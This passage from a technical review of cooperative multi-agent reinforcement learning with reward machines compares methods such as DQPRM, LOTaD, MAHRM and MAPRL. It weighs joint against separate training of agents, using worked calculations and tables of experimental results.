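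The goal can also include conditions that must hold throughout, such as never entering a forbidden area. Besides the buttons and rendezvous tasks, Varricchione and colleagues tested the method in an office grid and in WaterWorld, where positions and actions are continuous. They report that training with the generated machines was at least as sample-efficient as training with those from earlier work. The method makes the machines easier to produce, but comparing machines does not show whether agents should train separately.

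The designer must still describe the environment's main states and actions, and what each agent can observe. If that description is wrong, the agents may be unable to carry out the strategy.

Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and Russo (2023), in *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks*, have each agent learn its own machine from experience. Someone still has to divide the task, provide the events and signal when each agent has completed its part, but nobody has to specify the stages. Each agent trains alone, with random signals in place of its teammates, as in DQPRM:

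1. The agent starts with a machine that has only an initial and a final stage, with no connection between them.
2. It records the events in each episode and whether it completed its sub-task.
3. After its first success, a logic program looks for the smallest machine that reaches its final stage on the successful sequence but not on any unfinished one. Every shorter beginning of a successful sequence counts as unfinished.
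4. If the machine later reaches its final stage when the agent has not completed its sub-task, the program learns a new machine that also fits this example.

For example, if agent 1 succeeds after the events yellow, red and goal, then "yellow" and "yellow, red" become examples of unfinished episodes. The smallest machine that fits these examples may have fewer stages than one a person would write. Here, a single transition on the goal event would distinguish success from failure.

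Learning a machine for each agent is easier than learning one for the team, because the difficulty grows quickly with the number of stages. But each agent has to complete its sub-task by chance before it can learn a useful machine. It also resets its action values whenever its machine changes, losing part of what it had learned. And without a machine for the team, there is nothing to compare the agents' machines with in the bisimilarity check.

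### When agents block one another

In the Repairs grid, both stations are inside a hazardous region that only one robot can enter at a time. The robots have no information about this rule, and the reward machine does not include it.

Suppose robot 3 has to visit the yellow station and robot 2 the red one. Robot 3 completes its sub-task when it reaches the yellow station, and then has no reason to move. Robot 2 then can't enter the region, so the team fails. The division may still pass the bisimilarity check, which compares sequences of events but not where the robots stand between them.

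Training the robots separately would not reveal the problem, because robot 2 would always find the region empty and robot 3 would never delay anyone by staying there. Both could complete their sub-tasks in every training episode and still fail every time they run together.

LOTaD avoids this by giving each agent the current stage of the whole task, along with the small reward for completing it. Robot 3 can then learn to leave the region while the red station still needs a visit. When Shah and colleagues removed the information about the whole task from the agents' inputs, the robots mostly failed at Repairs. The agents also learned more slowly and less reliably in a cramped Overcooked kitchen, where one cook can block another's way to the pot. Removing it made little difference in the environments without such interference.

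The agents in this test trained together both with and without the extra information, so joint training alone was not enough to solve the problem. A robot also has to know whether its teammates still need something. The solution requires all agents to receive the same information about events during execution, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical.

If the designer knew about the region, adding "leave the region" to robot 3's sub-task might be enough for separate training to work. If the obstacle is unknown, the robots have to train together at some point. They could train alone first, as in CQ-learning, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

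### Is it inefficient to train agents one by one?

Shah and colleagues give a second reason for joint training: "it is inefficient to train individual agents independently". *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* instead names sample efficiency as the main benefit of training agents separately, because a centralized policy has to handle exponentially more states as the team grows.

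These claims do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different alternatives. The second is about a fully centralized learner, while LOTaD's agents act separately and share a network, so they never learn a table of joint actions. Shah and colleagues offer no experiment to support their claim, since none of their baselines trains agents separately.

A calculation shows how either side could be right. Suppose each agent, while exploring, is in the right place in one step out of ten, independently of the others. In separate training, the simulated signal arrives with probability 0.3, as in DQPRM. The table shows how many successes each agent has on average per 100 environment steps, if the separate runs share those steps equally.

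| What success requires | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent itself, in a team of three | 10 | 3.3 |
| Both agents in a team of two | 1 | 1.5 |
| All three agents in a team of three | 0.1 | 1 |
| All ten agents in a team of ten | 0.00000001 | 0.3 |

When an agent can succeed without help, joint training is three times as efficient for a team of three because every environment step gives all three agents experience. Separate training soon has a large advantage when several agents have to meet. Counting agent steps instead of environment steps would remove joint training's lead in the first row.

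The calculation covers only how often agents succeed early in training. It leaves out the value of experience with real teammates, which is essential in the hazardous region.

### Tasks that agents can only do together

Sometimes agents depend on one another at almost every stage. Zheng and Yu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines*, use a task called Pass, in which three agents must get through a door into another room. The door is open only while agents press two of four buttons. One solution is:

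1. Two agents press buttons A and B, and the third goes through.
2. One agent stays on A while the agent in the other room presses C, so the next agent can go through.
3. The two agents in the other room press C and D, and the last agent goes through.

Zheng and Yu list four such plans. Three agents can fill the roles in each plan in six ways, which gives 24 solutions. A single reward machine that covers them all needs 32 stages. Dividing it barely helps when every agent has to keep track of nearly everything its teammates do.

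MAHRM arranges small reward machines in a hierarchy. The top level chooses one of the four plans and assigns the roles. The middle level follows the plan's stages and gives each agent a simple job, such as pressing button A or entering the other room. At the bottom level, the agents learn the movements for these jobs. The method also rules out any assignment of jobs that could not advance the plan.

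MAHRM avoids a table of all joint movements but still relies on central coordination. The agents train together, and the upper levels continue to assign jobs during execution.

Zheng and Yu compared MAHRM with three methods over ten runs per task:

- DQPRM, with its divided machine.
- IQRM, in which agents learn together but separately update their own policies, using the team's whole machine.
- MODULAR, in which a central policy picks a sub-task for each agent.

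Only MAHRM learned Pass. The methods shared only part of their prior knowledge, although Zheng and Yu say that they all had the same. The 32-stage machine for DQPRM and IQRM contained the same 24 solutions but did not group them into plans and jobs, and MODULAR had only the individual events. The result therefore shows the value of a good hierarchy more clearly than the value of joint training.

Their navigation task is more informative about separate training. Teams of two, three or five agents have to reach an equal number of landmarks. IQRM and MODULAR both did better than DQPRM with two agents, but failed to learn good policies with three or five, where DQPRM eventually performed well, though unreliably. MAHRM did best at every team size.

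This is a rare comparison of agents trained separately with agents trained jointly using a reward machine for the same task. It suggests that separate training becomes more useful as the team grows, at least relative to independent learners. However, Zheng and Yu do not say whether one training step of DQPRM is a step by one agent or by every agent, so the results do not show which method used fewer environment steps.

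DQPRM is unstable because its machines handle one event at a time, but several agents may reach landmarks at the same moment. MAHRM's machines can react to combinations of events. In a crafting task where some agents had to collect objects simultaneously, MAHRM again did best.

### Planning first, then training alone

In *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, Trapasso and Jonsson train agents separately even when the agents must act at the same moment. Their method, MAPRL, uses a planner to work out how the agents should cooperate before learning begins.

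The designer describes the actions that matter to the team and how many agents each one needs. In one example, two agents start in the same place as a pen and a heavy box, and the goal is to move the box to place B and the pen to place C. Pushing the box takes at least two agents, while only one can pick up the pen. The planner might produce this plan:

1. Both agents push the box to B.
2. Agent 1 returns to the starting place and picks up the pen.
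3. Agent 1 carries the pen to C and drops it.

MAPRL turns each agent's part of the plan into a reward machine. Agent 1's machine has a stage for getting into position at the box, one for returning to the pen and one for reaching C with the pen. The agent learns the movements alone. When it reaches the required position, it automatically waits until its teammates are ready, and then the joint action happens without further choice by the agents.

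This removes much of the learning problem. The agents only learn how to reach the right places. They do not have to discover that two of them must push, or learn to choose "push" at the same step. But the planner does not look for the fastest plan, and the agents cannot switch plans if theirs turns out to be slow.

Trapasso and Jonsson tested MAPRL in three grid worlds. In the office, two managers must unlock a door at the same time. In the maze, groups have to cross bridges together because each bridge collapses after one crossing. In the temple, moving a boulder takes two explorers. The table shows how many training steps each method needed to reach a near-optimal policy.

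| Environment | Task | Agents | MAPRL | Fully centralized learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1 | 2 | 600 | 21,000 |
| Office | 2 | 2 | 900 | 65,000 |
| Office | 3 | 5 | 215,000 | Not feasible |
| Maze | 1 | 8 | 63,000 | Not feasible |
| Maze | 2 | 8 | 213,000 | Not feasible |
| Maze | 3 | 8 | 1,167,000 | Not feasible |
| Temple | 1 | 10 | 461,000 | Not feasible |
| Temple | 2 | 10 | 465,000 | Not feasible |
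| Temple | 3 | 10 | 575,000 | Not feasible |

Independent Q-learners never succeeded within 1.7 million steps. The fully centralized learner had a hand-written reward machine, but its table grew too large. The office has 144 cells. With only four moves per agent, a joint table for five agents needs (144 × 4)⁵ entries, or about 63 trillion, for each stage of the machine. A tabular version of VDN in which each agent used only its own position would need 2,880.

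The comparison shows that MAPRL can solve tasks with up to ten agents, but it does not isolate the effect of separate training. MAPRL's agents had a plan and automatic joint actions, and the paper does not describe either for the independent learners. It is also unclear how steps were counted. If one step means a step by every agent, as in DQPRM, the last temple task took 5.75 million environment steps. The two smallest results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description, in which episodes last 1,000 steps and tests take place only every 100 episodes.

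MAPRL also makes strict assumptions about the environment. Joint actions must have deterministic outcomes, though individual movements can be random. Nothing may disturb an agent while it waits, and each agent learns to move without considering its teammates' positions. The method therefore handles cooperation that the designer has listed, such as pushing a box, but not an unexpected obstacle such as the hazardous region in Repairs.

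### When the strict check fails

The bisimilarity check can also reject a division that would work. *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* gives an example with a flooded building. Agent 1 must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door. Agent 2 waits for the door to open and then starts a generator. If the generator starts before agent 1 has closed the pipe, the team fails.

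Agent 2 receives a signal when the door opens but not when the pipe closes. The two agents' machines therefore accept an order of events that the team's machine rejects:

| Order of events | Both agents' machines | Team's machine | Possible on the map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe, door, generator | Complete | Complete | Yes |
| Door, pipe, generator | Complete | Complete | No |
| Door, generator, pipe | Complete | Failed | No |

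The last row makes the strict check fail, but the harmful order can never occur. A one-way ramp separates the pipe from the door, so agent 1 cannot return to the pipe after unlocking the door.

The paper lets an expert state such facts in temporal logic, and a program converts them into an automaton C that rejects impossible orders. The new check compares the two sides only after combining each with C:

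R ∥ C ≅ (R₁ ∥ … ∥ R_N) ∥ C

Here R is the team's machine, R₁ to R_N are the agents' machines, ∥ means running machines side by side, and ≅ means the results are bisimilar. The relaxed check accepts every division that passes the strict one, and the paper proves the same bounds on the team's success rate. The proof depends on the expert being right. If agent 1 could in fact go back up the ramp, it might learn to open the door first, and the real team could fail.

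The same knowledge shortens training. If agent 1 unlocks the door while the pipe is still open, it can no longer complete its sub-task, so the algorithm ends the episode instead of exploring until time runs out, as an ordinary learner would.

Over 50 runs on the generator task, separate training converged in about a tenth as many steps as a fully centralized Q-learner. If the graph counts steps as the algorithm does, each counted step includes a step by both agents, so the saving in environment steps is about a factor of five. The centralized learner also improved when given the causal information. On a version of the buttons task, it did not converge within a million steps in either of its two runs. These experiments also left out VDN and QMIX.

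In another task, agents can work out what happened without exchanging messages. Two agents enter a laboratory after either a fire or a radiation leak. One can sense only heat and the other only radiation, and each must go to the right tool. Because exactly one accident has happened, an agent that senses nothing can conclude that it was the kind it cannot sense. Agents trained separately again needed far fewer samples than the centralized learner.

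### One team for many tasks

All the methods so far train a team for one task, or for different ways of dividing it. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that can carry out many tasks without retraining. Each agent receives its own task as an automaton, such as "reach token 6 and then token 8". Agents sometimes need each other's help, because a door stays open only while an agent stands on its button.

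The agents train together with independent PPO. At every step, each agent sees the whole environment and what remains of every agent's task. The team earns a reward when all tasks are complete, and each agent receives an additional reward:

F_i = γ Φ_i(next step) − Φ_i(now)

Φ_i is 1 if agent i has completed its own task and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the agent gains 0.99 when it finishes and then loses 0.01 at every step until the team finishes. A robot therefore has a reason to keep helping instead of stopping in the hazardous region when its own work is done.

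Without this extra reward, every version got stuck with poor policies. In the two-agent environments, versions that had to remember their progress instead of seeing the remaining tasks succeeded at most half the time.

The network also needs a useful description of each automaton. Yalcinkaya and colleagues compared a pretrained description with one that the agents learned along with their policies. In the environment with buttons, teams of two agents succeeded 82.1% of the time with the pretrained description and 85.9% with the learned one. Teams of four succeeded 73.6% of the time with the pretrained description and 56.8% with the learned one. Pretraining helped only the larger team, where the agents had more to learn at once.

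The agents did worse on tasks longer than those they had trained on. With four agents and the pretrained description, success on tasks that require reaching tokens in order fell from 75.1% to 48.2% when the maximum size of the automata rose from five to ten states.

The trained value functions can also help assign tasks. Before an episode, the team adds up the agents' predicted values for every possible assignment and picks the one with the highest total. In one environment with two agents, this raised the success rate from 87.0% to 91.4%. Checking every assignment soon becomes impractical, because the number of assignments grows from 24 with four agents to more than 3.6 million with ten.

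Yalcinkaya and colleagues compared only variants of their own method because they knew of no earlier work on the same problem. Their experiments do not test whether separately trained agents could learn the same range of tasks. Such agents would have little incentive to learn to hold a door for another agent unless a designer made that part of their task.

### Learning roles from the team's reward

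Some CTDE methods divide the work without a reward machine or other symbolic description of the task. RODE, which Tonghan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, groups actions with similar effects into roles. Each agent chooses a role for several steps at a time and considers only that role's actions, so it has fewer actions to explore. In other methods, a high-level policy chooses sub-tasks and a low-level policy carries them out. Zheng and Yu cite work by Tang and colleagues that uses QMIX to train the high-level policies, and a method by Yang and colleagues that discovers sub-tasks by encouraging distinct behaviors.

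These methods need much less from the designer than a reward machine does. But they have to learn from the team's reward which roles or sub-tasks are useful, and this is difficult when the reward is sparse.

### The missing comparison

None of the experiments described above compares QMIX or MAPPO with separately trained agents given the same task and prior knowledge, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere.

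| Work | How its agents train | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Together | Joint training with a fixed division or none |
| Zheng and Yu | Together | DQPRM, IQRM and MODULAR |
| Trapasso and Jonsson | Separately | A fully centralized learner and independent learners |
| *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* | Separately | A fully centralized learner |
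| Yalcinkaya and colleagues | Together | Variants of the same method |

Trapasso and Jonsson say they left out QMIX and similar methods because these "collapse on strongly coupled tasks". They cite *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which tested QMIX. In one of the paper's environments, taxis must transport two, three or four passengers without crashing into each other. After 3 million environment steps, QMIX had a success rate close to zero on all three tasks, while the paper's own method, MaRePReL, learned them.

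This result does not support the claim about strongly coupled tasks. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the cooperation in their experiments as "loosely coupled", because the agents work in parallel on jobs that a central planner assigns. They leave tasks that require joint action for future work.

It also does not show that separate training is better than QMIX, because MaRePReL's agents train jointly in a shared environment, as QMIX's do. Unlike QMIX, MaRePReL had the advantage of a planner that divides the task and assigns the parts, and of expert rules that remove irrelevant information from each agent's input. A taxi on its way to a passenger, for example, does not need to know where the other passengers are.

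Prabhakar and colleagues gave one baseline some of the planner's knowledge. Its agents used ordinary deep Q-learning and received a description of their current plan as an extra input, but they also had a success rate close to zero in the taxi tasks. The description was only four numbers, and the agents still lacked the simplified inputs and the separate policy for each kind of job. Knowing the plan in this form was therefore not enough, but the experiment did not test QMIX with everything MaRePReL had.
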